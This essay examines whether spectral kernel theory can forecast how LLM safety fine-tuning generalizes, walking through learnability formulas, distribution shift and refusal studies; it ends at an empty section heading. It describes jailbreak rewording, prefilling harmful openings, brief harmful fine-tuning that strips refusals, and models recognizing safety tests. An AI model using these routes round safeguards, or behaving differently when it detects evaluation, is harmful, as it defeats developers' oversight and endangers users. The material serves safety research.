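# Can the spectral theory of representations predict whether safety fine-tuning generalizes?

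## What is being predicted, and from what?

Safety fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained language model so that it refuses harmful requests, answers honestly or otherwise behaves safely. The training uses a limited set of examples, and the model must then handle prompts that look nothing like them. Spectral theories of generalization, a part of learning theory, might help predict how well it will do so. They use the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix that describes some aspect of a model to predict which patterns the model will learn from a given amount of data and which it will miss. These predictions are accurate for certain simple learners, but a language model is not obviously one of them, so whether the theory applies to it has to be tested.

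Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse a few thousand harmful requests. Users will send millions of others. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) points out that safety datasets are often much smaller and less varied than pretraining data and are generally in English, while the model can also process other languages and formats. Even rewording a request can change whether the model refuses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which had gone through refusal training, answered the one worded like an engineering exercise and declined the blunter one.

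The developer wants to know where refusal will hold without testing every situation. Ordinary pre-release tests are a weak guide to this. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) notes that they cover too few uses and rely on deliberately difficult prompts, and that models sometimes recognize them as tests.

### Training methods and their targets

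Supervised fine-tuning gives the model prompts paired with good responses and raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in those responses. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which people or another model preferred. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on those pairs, while reinforcement learning from human feedback first uses them to train a separate reward model that scores responses. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from a reward model or from a fixed rule, such as checking a mathematical answer. Developers often combine these methods. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the public Tülu 3 recipe, which uses supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then rule-based reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning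 is the closest to the textbook problem that spectral theory solves because its targets stay fixed throughout training, whereas in reinforcement learning the training data change as the model changes.

Refusal is convenient to study because it is so stereotyped. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) reports that Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A researcher can therefore reduce the behaviour to one number per prompt, the log-odds that the response opens with a refusal, and study how training on some prompts changes that number on others.

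Safety training no longer always aims at that target. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced refusal training with what Yuan and colleagues call safe-completion training, which rewards the product of a helpfulness score and a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A partial answer that leaves out the dangerous details can earn more than a flat refusal, so counting refusals no longer measures what the training was meant to achieve.

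Honesty is harder to measure. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, rules out lies and also false impressions created through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It exempts performative assertions, such as a persuasive essay that a user has asked for. No stock phrase therefore marks an honest answer, and the same sentence can be honest in one conversation and deceptive in another. To predict whether honesty generalizes, researchers must first choose a measurable proxy for it, and the result may depend on which one they choose.

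### Transfer, persistence and three senses of "shallow"

Safety training can fail at transfer or at persistence. *Transfer* means that the trained behaviour also appears on prompts from a distribution that the training did not use. *Persistence* means that the behaviour survives when someone later trains the model on something else. A model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Safety fine-tuning can fail to persist even when no one intends harm. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries, the share of harmful instructions it complied with rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training on database queries raised it to 15.4%, and training on school mathematics raised it only to 3.3%. For Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the same dialogue data raised the share only from 1.8% to 2.0%. A useful theory would have to explain why the effect differs between datasets and between models.

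People call safety training "shallow" in three senses, and arguments go wrong when they slide from one to another.

- **Shallow in tokens.** The training has changed only the first few tokens of the response. Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their untrained counterparts along the text of harmful answers, and found the difference in next-token probabilities concentrated at the start. If they forced the untrained Llama-2-7B to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Forcing safety-trained models to begin with a few tokens of a harmful answer had the reverse effect, and took the rate from near zero to over 50%.
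- **Shallow in coverage.** The behaviour appears only on familiar kinds of prompt. This is a failure of transfer.
- **Shallow in persistence.** Later training easily undoes the behaviour. Six gradient steps on 100 harmful examples took Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9% harmful answers in the same study.

There is evidence that the token sense and the persistence sense are connected. Qi and colleagues repeated the harmful fine-tuning with a penalty on changes to the opening tokens, strongest for the first five, and the rate ended at 4.6% instead of 88.9%. Depth in tokens also depends on how the safety training is done. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a staged version and finds that the staged version suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly at token positions 20 to 100. But this result doesn't establish coverage, because the test prompts came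 from the training distribution, and a model could pass the test while failing on every unfamiliar kind of request.

### Why good and bad behaviour spread by the same rule

Take a single number that the model computes for a prompt, such as the log-odds of refusing, and write it $f$. One step of gradient descent on a training prompt $x$ moves the parameters along the gradient $\nabla f(x)$. The effect on any other prompt $x'$ depends on how far that move lines up with the gradient there. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, write the change as

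$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\,\chi\,K(x',x), \qquad K(x',x)=\langle \nabla f(x'),\nabla f(x)\rangle .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\chi$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on $x$, which sets the direction and size of the correction. The function $K$ is the tangent kernel. The output on $x'$ moves with the output on $x$ when $K$ is large and positive, and does not change when $K$ is zero.

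The formula applies to both desirable and undesirable behaviour. If $x$ is a harmful request in English and $x'$ is the same request in another language, a large $K$ means that refusal transfers. If $x'$ is instead a harmless question about how to kill a stalled computer process, a large $K$ means that the model starts refusing questions it should answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies an equation of this form to this problem, called over-refusal, and follows only the first token of the response to keep the calculation manageable. If $x$ is a mathematics exercise from a later round of training and $x'$ is a harmful request, the kernel bears on whether refusal persists through that training. If $x$ comes from a narrow set of bad examples, a large $K$ between $x$ and unrelated prompts would produce emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that sometimes follows such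 training.

Developers already worry about this kind of spread. Askell and colleagues write that training a model on even quite narrow behaviour "often has broad effects" on its understanding of itself. They suggest, for example, that a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might teach the model that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person it is talking to.

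Experiments on unwanted spread test the theory as directly as experiments on refusal do. If a predictor worked for refusal but failed for emergent misalignment, its success would probably come from something other than the kernel. However, the equation covers only one small training step. Adding up thousands of steps with a single fixed $K$ requires assuming that fine-tuning barely changes the kernel.

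### Eigenvalues, and four matrices that have them

Picture a cloud of points on a sheet of paper, centred on the origin and stretched along the diagonal from lower left to upper right. Its covariance matrix records how much the points vary horizontally, how much vertically and how far the two go together. Say it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. This matrix has an eigenvector $(1,1)$ with eigenvalue 9 and another at right angles to it, $(1,-1)$, with eigenvalue 1. For a covariance matrix the eigenvalues are variances, so the cloud has a standard deviation of 3 along its long axis and 1 across it.

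The spectrum is just the pair of numbers 9 and 1. Rotating the cloud of points turns the eigenvectors but leaves the spectrum unchanged. The spectrum therefore doesn't show whether harmful and harmless prompts differ along the cloud's long axis or its short one. A learner that favours high-variance directions will separate the prompts easily in the first case and struggle in the second.

Work on language models uses the spectra of at least four different matrices.

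In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), Li, Agrawal and colleagues run a model on a set of texts, record the activation vector at the last token of each, and compute the covariance of those vectors, called the *activation covariance*. A large eigenvalue of this covariance corresponds to a direction along which activations vary a lot across those texts. The calculation uses no gradients or training targets.

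Evaluating the *tangent kernel* on every pair from a set of prompts gives a matrix with one row and one column per prompt. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of outputs across the prompts. While the kernel stays fixed, gradient descent fits patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

*Weight matrices* have singular values, which measure how strongly a layer amplifies an input that points in a given direction. They can be computed without prompts, which are needed only to study where inputs lie relative to those directions. Jain and colleagues studied this and found that safety fine-tuning makes small changes to the weights that push unsafe inputs towards the null space, the set of directions that a matrix sends to zero.

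The *Fisher matrix* has a row and a column for every parameter of the model. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, define it as the average, over prompts and the model's own responses, of

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\top},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. If the model starts out optimal on a safety skill, a small parameter change $\Delta\theta$ costs it about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^{\top}F\Delta\theta$ of that skill, with $F$ the Fisher matrix for the skill's prompts. Large eigenvalues therefore mark the parameter changes that do most damage. Springer and colleagues expect a few such directions to dominate, with almost no curvature in the rest.

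These matrices coincide only in special cases. If training changes only a final linear layer, the tangent kernel reduces to inner products of activations, and its spectrum follows from how the activations vary. This no longer holds when training also changes earlier layers. The Fisher matrix and the tangent kernel both come from gradients. For a model trained on squared error, they share their nonzero eigenvalues, but a language model's Fisher matrix also weights the gradients by the probabilities of its possible outputs.

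This distinction is easy to miss because the same summary statistics are used for different matrices. Li and colleagues compute the effective rank of the activation covariance, which is roughly the number of directions over which the variance spreads (about 1.4 for the cloud above). *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) also computes an effective rank, but of the tangent kernel, so a finding about one effective rank is not evidence about the other.

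High-variance directions are also not necessarily important for behaviour. When Li and colleagues removed the ten highest-variance directions from the activations of Pythia-1B, a small open model, its accuracy on a science quiz rose from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept only those ten, its accuracy fell to 0.225.

### What counts as a forecast

An explanation starts from a known outcome. Jain and colleagues showed that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, produce activations close to those of safe prompts. This plausibly explains why jailbreaks succeed, but the prompts were already known to be attacks. A correlation means only that some spectral quantity and some measure of transfer rise together across a set of models, perhaps because both depend on model size or length of training.

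A prediction should count as a forecast only if the forecaster commits to it before seeing the outcome, it concerns prompts outside the training distribution, and it beats a simple baseline.

Predictions that look accurate often fail to beat a simple baseline. Williams and colleagues estimated how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways, and froze the predictions for their main analysis before looking at data from real use. Across GPT-5.4 and two earlier releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Yet for GPT-5.4 the method was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, because many rates had barely changed. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the method beat this baseline in 8. For refusal, the simple baseline is that a model will refuse unfamiliar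 harmful prompts as often as familiar ones, and a spectral forecast is useful only where that assumption is wrong.

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a similar benchmark for unwanted generalization. The forecaster predicts, before training, whether a dataset will make a model significantly worse on a failure such as deception or sycophancy. The strongest models and some of the datasets are held out for testing. Raw accuracy is a poor measure on this benchmark because only about 22% of the test cases turn out badly, so a forecaster that always answers "no" is right about 78% of the time.

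The value of a forecast also depends on when it is made. By measuring the spectrum on the pretrained model, a developer could learn of a possible problem before the training run. If the developer measures it afterwards on prompts they already have, they could instead run the model on those prompts and read the answers.

Random variation between training runs also limits prediction. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports repeated training runs of classifiers that flag unsafe prompts, identical except for the random seed. Outside the training distribution, the share of harmless prompts they wrongly flagged had a standard deviation of 8.8 to 19.6 percentage points across seeds. With that much variation, a single training run cannot confirm or refute a forecast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends comparing runs across seeds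 to judge how reliable a forecast is.

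## How do eigenvalues decide what a kernel method learns?

If the kernel stays fixed throughout training, a model's final predictions follow from a short formula, and theorists have worked out how large its test error will be on average. A *kernel* is a function $K(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. The tangent kernel is one example. (Formally, the matrix of its values on any set of inputs must be symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues.) *Kernel ridge regression* predicts a number for a new input $x$ by comparing it with each of $n$ training inputs:

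$$\hat f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\,K(x,x_j),\qquad a=(\mathbf K+\delta I)^{-1}y .$$

The matrix $\mathbf K$ holds the similarities between training inputs, and $y$ lists their target values. The *ridge* $\delta$ penalizes complicated solutions. When $\delta = 0$, the prediction matches every training target exactly. Suppose the inputs are prompts, and the target is $+1$ for prompts the model should refuse and $-1$ for prompts it should answer. The prediction for a new prompt then depends on which training prompts it resembles.

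The formula matters for neural networks because a very wide network trained from a suitable random start to zero squared error makes the same predictions as kernel regression with the tangent kernel and no ridge. A pretrained model already makes predictions before fine-tuning, so $y$ would instead list the differences between the training targets and those predictions.

### Splitting a target into patterns

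An *eigenfunction* of a kernel is a pattern of outputs that the kernel rescales without changing its shape. Multiply the pattern $\phi_i(x')$ by $K(x,x')$, average over randomly drawn inputs $x'$, and the result is the same pattern times its eigenvalue:

$$\mathbb E_{x'}\!\left[K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\right]=\lambda_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

If the inputs are points on a circle and the kernel depends only on the distance between them, the eigenfunctions are waves around the circle. Common kernels give low-frequency waves large eigenvalues and high-frequency waves small ones. Eigenfunctions are defined by an average over the input distribution, so the same kernel has different eigenfunctions on chat messages and on computer code.

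Any target that the kernel can express is a weighted sum of the eigenfunctions, $f(x)=\sum_i v_i\phi_i(x)$, where $v_i$ is the amount of $\phi_i$ in the target. An eigenfunction together with its eigenvalue is a *mode*. The usual scaling gives each eigenfunction an average square of 1, so $\sum_i v_i^2$ is the average square of the target, or its *power*.

### From eigenvalues to test error

In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) used methods from statistical physics to derive the test error of kernel regression for each eigenmode. In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) reached equivalent equations through a simpler derivation, which follows.

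The predictions of kernel regression depend linearly on the training targets. The learned amount of each pattern is therefore a linear function of the true amounts, and averaging over random training sets leaves a simple shrinkage. The average learned amount of pattern $i$ is $L_i v_i$, with

$$L_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}.$$

The fraction $L_i$ is the *learnability* of mode $i$. It is close to 1 when the mode's eigenvalue is far above the threshold $\kappa$ and close to 0 when the eigenvalue is far below $\kappa$.

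A conservation law fixes the threshold. Simon and colleagues proved that with no ridge, the learnabilities of all modes add up to exactly $n$, the number of training examples. A ridge uses up part of this budget. So $\kappa$ is the positive number that solves

$$n=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa}+\frac{\delta}{\kappa}.$$

More examples lower $\kappa$, which lets the kernel learn modes with smaller eigenvalues. Raising one eigenvalue increases that mode's learnability but reduces that of the others, so no kernel can learn every mode well.

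The average squared error on new inputs is then

$$\text{test error}=\frac{n}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\left[\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\epsilon^2\right],$$

where $\epsilon^2$ is the variance of any random noise in the targets. The sum inside the brackets is the part of the target that the average prediction misses. The factor in front, which is always above 1, accounts for the extra error that comes from having one particular random training set.

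### A worked example

Take a kernel with 10 strong modes of eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 weak modes of eigenvalue 0.01, and train on 100 examples with no ridge and no noise. The threshold must satisfy

$$100=\frac{10\times 1}{1+\kappa}+\frac{1000\times 0.01}{0.01+\kappa},$$

and $\kappa=0.1$ solves it, since the two terms are then 9.09 and 90.91. Each strong mode has a learnability of $1/1.1=0.91$ and each weak one $0.01/0.11=0.09$. Most of the budget goes to the weak modes, but there are so many of them that each gets very little.

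The squares of the learnabilities add up to 16.5, so the factor in front is $100/83.5=1.2$. A target of unit power that lies entirely on the strong modes has an error of $1.2\times0.09^2\approx0.01$. If the same power lies entirely on the weak modes, the error is $1.2\times0.91^2\approx0.99$. Predicting zero for every input would give an error of 1, so training barely reduces the error in the second case.

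The same equations give the errors for other amounts of data. The last column adds noise with a variance of 0.01, or 1% of the target's power.

| Training examples | $\kappa$ | Target on strong modes | Target on weak modes | Weak modes, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.61 | 0.45 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | below 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1.02 |

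With 10 examples, the error on a weak-mode target is above 1, which is worse than with no training. Simon and colleagues show that the first examples raise the error on any mode whose eigenvalue is below $\sum_j\lambda_j^2/\big(2(\sum_j\lambda_j+\delta)\big)$, which is about 0.25 here. The few examples look as if they came from a strong pattern, so the learner fits that pattern instead of the weak one.

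Noise causes a different problem at 1,000 examples. There are almost as many examples as modes, so the factor in front rises to 101, and even a trace of noise cancels what the learner gained. This is a case of *double descent*, in which error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2020) traces the peak to variation between training sets and shows that a larger ridge can remove it. In the example, a ridge of 1 reduces the error from 1.02 to 0.18.

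### The spectrum is only half of the prediction

In the row for 100 examples, one spectrum goes with an error of 0.01 and with an error of 0.99. The eigenvalues predict nothing about a task until someone works out how much of the target lies on each eigenfunction. Canatar and colleagues call this match *task-model alignment*. They measure it by the share of the target's power in the first $\rho$ modes, counted from the largest eigenvalue down:

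$$C(\rho)=\frac{\sum_{i\le\rho}v_i^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}.$$

They proved that if two noiseless targets share a kernel and a data distribution, the one with the higher $C(\rho)$ at every $\rho$ has lower error relative to its power at every training-set size. This guarantee doesn't extend to comparing two kernels, because their eigenvalues also differ.

Their experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shows the effect on real data. They used the same kernel for two tasks, telling 0s from 1s and 8s from 9s. The eigenvalues were almost the same for both tasks, but the error fell much faster for 0s and 1s, where more of the target's power lay in the top modes.

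Suppose the strong modes of a model's kernel track violent vocabulary and the weak ones track whether an answer would help someone do harm. If the correct refusals depend equally on both, the model would learn 91% of the vocabulary pattern and 9% of the harm pattern from 100 examples, as in the worked example. It would refuse questions about killing a computer process and answer dangerous questions that are politely worded. Simon and colleagues suggest building toy safety problems of this sort, in which a kernel method could learn either the intended function or a simpler but undesirable one.

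"Simple" here means simple for the kernel, which can differ from what a person finds simple. The parity function, which indicates whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s, takes one line to describe. But Simon and colleagues proved that every kernel unaffected by rotating its inputs, including the tangent kernel of a very wide fully connected network, requires exponentially more examples to learn parity as the strings get longer. For 21 bits, reducing the error to 0.25 takes at least 524,288 examples, a quarter of all possible strings.

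Training time matters as well as data. Stopping gradient descent early has nearly the same effect as adding a ridge $\delta$, and Simon and colleagues use $n/\delta$ as the equivalent training time. In a short run, the threshold $\kappa$ is roughly 1 divided by that time, so extra examples barely help unless training also lasts longer. In a long run, the amount of data sets the threshold. If fine-tuning followed these equations, a developer whose model had missed a weak pattern would need to know whether training time or the amount of data was setting $\kappa$ before collecting more examples.

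### How well the formula fits kernels and wide networks

The predicted error matches that of actual kernel regression very closely. On 8,000 MNIST images, Bordelon and colleagues found that it agreed with the error of both tangent-kernel regression and a trained network. They also trained a four-layer network with 500 units in each hidden layer on artificial data. As predicted, the network began to learn a second-degree pattern only after about 200 examples and never learned a fourth-degree one in the range they tested.

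Simon and colleagues found that the theory agreed well with experiments on two-class problems from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In one experiment they narrowed the network to only 20 units per layer, and the theory still agreed with the results. But when Canatar and colleagues trained a network with 50,000 hidden units, it followed the predicted curve until the training set became large, and then departed from it because the network's width was finite.

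These tests check the formula, but they are weak evidence that anyone could use it to forecast. Canatar and colleagues used the whole dataset, including the test images and their labels, to find the eigenfunctions and how much of the target lies along each one. Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022), in *More Than a Toy*, call this kind of formula an "omniscient" estimate for that reason. A safety developer is somewhat better placed than the name suggests, because they can often say what the right response to a prompt is before any model answers it, although they can't do this for kinds of prompt they haven't thought of.

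*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* (Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues, 2025) approximates each eigenvalue from the covariance of the input data, for kernels unaffected by rotation. If $\gamma_i$ is the variance of the data along its $i$-th principal direction, a pattern that is linear in that direction has the eigenvalue $c_1\gamma_i$, and one that multiplies the coordinates along directions $i$ and $j$ has $c_2\gamma_i\gamma_j$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the kernel. Patterns along high-variance directions are therefore easier to learn, and combinations of several directions are harder. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues used this approximation and the target's polynomial components to predict error curves on the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet without computing a kernel matrix.

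This result specifies how a covariance spectrum is used in prediction, which a finding about a language model's activation covariance would not do on its own. The result requires roughly Gaussian data, and the approximation got worse as Karkada and colleagues moved from photographs to handwritten digits and then to tables of measurements. Estimating the target's components still requires labelled examples.

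*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) applied the equations to a task closer to what language models do. Each input contained several examples of a hidden linear rule, and the learner had to apply that rule to one more case. In one experiment, kernel regression trained on 16 rules first learned a general method that also worked for new rules. The theory predicts that with far more data it will memorize the 16 rules, and its error on new rules will rise again while its error on the 16 keeps falling. In this setting, the general method is approximately an incomplete version of the memorized one, containing only its simplest patterns.

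### Predicting from pretrained networks

Wei and colleagues studied a setting closer to fine-tuning. They computed the tangent kernels of image networks called ResNets, most of them pretrained on ImageNet, and ran kernel regression on new tasks such as recognizing flowers or food. They asked which formulas could predict the test error from the training data alone.

The best was an old one, the *generalized cross-validation* (GCV) estimator. It rests on a relation that also appears in the equations of Simon and colleagues, in which the training error is a known fraction of the test error. Turned round, the relation gives

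$$\text{test error}\approx\left(\frac{n\hat\kappa}{\delta}\right)^{2}\times\text{training error},\qquad \frac1{\hat\kappa}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\mu_j+\delta},$$

where the $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of the training matrix $\mathbf K$. Nobody has to know the true eigenfunctions, because the training error already reflects how well the target fits them.

Across five combinations of network and dataset, GCV's estimates correlated with the true error at 0.979 to 0.999 as the amount of data and the ridge varied. Over 90% of the estimates were within 0.09 of the true error in both absolute and relative terms. A formula that used only the spectrum did much worse, with correlations between 0.080 and 0.977, even though Wei and colleagues had tuned its two free parameters to the observed errors. Estimates based on the size of the learned weights correlated negatively with the true error in every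 case.

They also compared networks before and after pretraining. Pretraining made the kernels' eigenvalues decay more slowly, spreading the variance over more directions. The pretrained kernels were still better because the targets lay more on the leading modes, so judging by eigenvalue decay alone would have favored the wrong kernel. For a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, the error of the untrained network's kernel shrank as $n^{-0.014}$, and that of the pretrained one as $n^{-0.124}$. Doubling the data thus removed about 1% of the error in the first case and 8% in the second.

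This is the strongest evidence here that spectral theory can be informative about pretrained representations. However, GCV predicted only the error of kernel regression on more images from the same dataset. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same networks did better than regression with their tangent kernels, misclassifying 15.9% of CIFAR-100 images compared with 19.0%, and 15.3% of food images compared with 21.3%. Regression on the last layer's activations did much worse, at 33.9% and 33.7%. For these networks, the tangent kernel approximated fine-tuning fairly well, while the final activations, which are easier to measure, approximated it poorly.

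### Which assumptions safety training breaks

The shrinkage formula needs predictions that are linear in the targets, which squared loss provides. Supervised fine-tuning of language models normally uses cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the desired tokens, and DPO uses a logistic loss, neither of which gives a linear relation. Simon and colleagues cite an extension of the theory to all convex losses, which partly closes this gap. But the choice of loss can change what a model learns as well as how fast. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024) found that linear classifiers for images of clothing depended only on the average and covariance of each class when trained with squared loss, but were also affected by finer structure in the images when trained with other losses.

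The kernel must be fixed, meaning that its eigenfunctions stay the same throughout training. Experiments are needed to test whether this holds for language-model fine-tuning, and the better results of fine-tuned ResNets are a reason to doubt it.

The derivations assume a typical random training sample, treating the eigenfunctions' values on the training inputs as if they were independent Gaussian numbers. The theory usually works even though the values aren't independent Gaussians. *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression* (2024) proves error bounds for the formula at finite sample sizes, under conditions that are hard to verify. Gaussian substitutes sometimes fail. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) replaced images of handwritten digits with Gaussian data of the same mean and covariance, and the classifier's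 performance changed substantially.

*Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression* (Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2022) describes a case in which the spectral theory underestimates the error. The inputs lie on a line, with positive labels on one side of zero, negative labels on the other and few inputs near the boundary. With no ridge, the error depends almost entirely on the two training points closest to zero, so even large training sets of the same size can give quite different errors. In one version, eight times as much data cuts the error eightfold, while the spectral formula predicts a sixteenfold cut. The prediction becomes accurate when the ridge is large enough, and the discrepancy shrinks as the number of input dimensions grows. The theory could fail in the same way for refusal if a few borderline prompts determine where the model switches from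 answering to refusing.

Safety data are also non-random by design. Developers write or select the training prompts, attackers choose theirs to cause failures, and in reinforcement learning the model produces its own training responses. The formula assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, and it gives the average error over that distribution. With targets of $+1$ and $-1$, a completely reversed answer has a squared error of 4, so an average error of 0.01 could mean that the model reverses its answer on one prompt in 400, and an attacker needs to find only one such prompt.

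## What changes when test prompts differ from training prompts?

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) extends the learnability formula to predict error on test inputs from a different distribution than the training inputs. The extended formula still uses the eigenvalues and how much of the target lies on each eigenfunction, but it also requires a description of how the eigenfunctions behave on the test inputs, which the training spectrum does not contain.

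### The overlap matrix

Across training inputs, each eigenfunction has an average square of 1, and multiplying any two together gives an average of 0. Neither property has to hold on other inputs. Canatar and colleagues record the difference in an *overlap matrix*, which averages over test inputs instead:

$$O_{ij}=\mathbb E_{x\sim\text{test}}\left[\phi_i(x)\,\phi_j(x)\right].$$

When the training and test distributions match, this matrix has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. A diagonal entry above 1 means that a pattern is stronger on test inputs than on training inputs. A nonzero entry off the diagonal means that two patterns uncorrelated in training are correlated in testing.

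In the notation of the learnability formula, the average squared error on the test inputs is

$$\text{test error}=\sum_{i,j}(1-L_i)v_i\,O_{ij}\,(1-L_j)v_j+\frac{\sum_i O_{ii}L_i^2}{n-\sum_i L_i^2}\left[\sum_i(1-L_i)^2v_i^2+\epsilon^2\right],$$

where the error is the distance from the noise-free target. The double sum is the part of the target that the average prediction misses, and the overlap matrix sets how heavily each miss counts. The rest is the extra error from having one particular training set. The learnabilities $L_i$ depend only on the training distribution. Changing the test inputs therefore leaves the learned function as it was and changes only which of its mistakes show up.

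The earlier kernel, with 10 strong modes and 1,000 weak ones, is trained on 100 examples. For a target with half its power in each group, the error is 0.50 on inputs like those in training. If the average square of the weak modes doubles on the test inputs, the error rises to 0.95, and if it halves, the error falls to 0.27. The shift also changes the target's power, to 1.5 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. But the error still changes as a share of that power, from 50% to 64% and 36% respectively.

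A shift can help when the test inputs give less weight to the patterns the model failed to learn, or when off-diagonal entries make two errors cancel. In the extreme case, the model is tested only on the single input where it is most accurate. This is a warning about benchmarks for safety developers, because a model can score better on a new test set than on the old one even if the new prompts look no more familiar to a person.

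### How the formula did on real data

Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 1,000 MNIST images of 8s and 9s. They trained on a uniform sample of the images, then varied how often each image appeared in the test distribution to search for the lowest and highest predicted error. Images that were common in the low-error distribution were rare in the high-error one. They ran kernel regression and trained networks with 2,000 units per layer. Over 35 trials, the measured errors for both methods closely matched the predicted curves on the low-error, high-error and unshifted test distributions.

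They also kept the test distribution uniform and chose which images to train on. With 30 training examples, the best choices were typical 8s and 9s, close to the centre of their class. Training on these gave better results than training on a uniform sample of the same size, but with more data, the same selection could do worse than a uniform sample. If this carried over to refusal, the best small safety dataset would contain plain, typical harmful requests, and a developer who later expanded it would also need to change its composition.

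As in the earlier tests, the calculation used every image's label, so the result is weak evidence that the theory can forecast generalization. Every test image could also have appeared in training, so the experiments reweighted a known set of inputs and introduced no new kinds of input. Canatar and colleagues point out that choosing training data this way requires knowing the exact test distribution. No one knows the distribution of an attacker's prompts in advance.

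Their derivation relied on the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, used random matrix theory to get a comparable result for ridge regression on a fixed set of features. They make mild assumptions about the data and also allow the correct answers to differ between training and testing, as they would if a developer changed its policy on what to refuse. The error again depends on how the target lines up with the training and test covariance matrices.

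A developer who tunes regularization on familiar prompts may choose the wrong amount for unfamiliar ones. Patil and colleagues trained on MNIST and removed some digits from the test set to create a shift. With no digits removed, the best ridge was 1.03. With three removed, it was −0.48, which undid some of the shrinkage that the method normally applies.

### Patterns that the training data never show

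The harder case is a pattern that doesn't vary in the training data at all. Canatar and colleagues studied this case in linear regression, where the error can be calculated exactly. If training inputs vary in only some directions and the target also depends on others, the error from those other directions remains no matter how many examples the learner sees. This error equals the target's power in the unseen directions multiplied by the variance of the test inputs in those directions, so it disappears if the test inputs don't vary there either.

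A narrow training set can still be the better choice when data are scarce. In one example, the target depended on 60 directions but had nearly all its power in 40 of them. With fewer than 60 examples, training on only those 40 directions gave a lower error than training on all 60, because the learner had fewer directions to estimate. With more examples, training on all 60 gave the lower error, and training on only 40 left an error that more data could not reduce. A small pilot study could therefore favour a dataset that would do worse in a larger training run.

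The effect of a gap in the training data also depends on the kind of function being learned. A linear rule learned on a short interval extends to a longer one without extra examples. For a wavy function of one variable, Canatar and colleagues needed about as many examples as the kernel had features when the training inputs covered the whole range, and over a hundred times as many when the test inputs lay outside the training range.

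General guarantees are of limited use here. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (2025) reviews a result that ordinary kernel ridge regression remains as good as any method in the worst case, provided that no input is too much more common in testing than in training. A kind of prompt that appears only in testing violates that condition. Other guarantees add a penalty for the distance between the two distributions, but *Into the danger zone* (2026) notes that these are informative only for small shifts. In its experiments, error kept falling with more data even when the distance was large, so distance alone is a poor guide to whether more data will help.

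### A toy model of refusal

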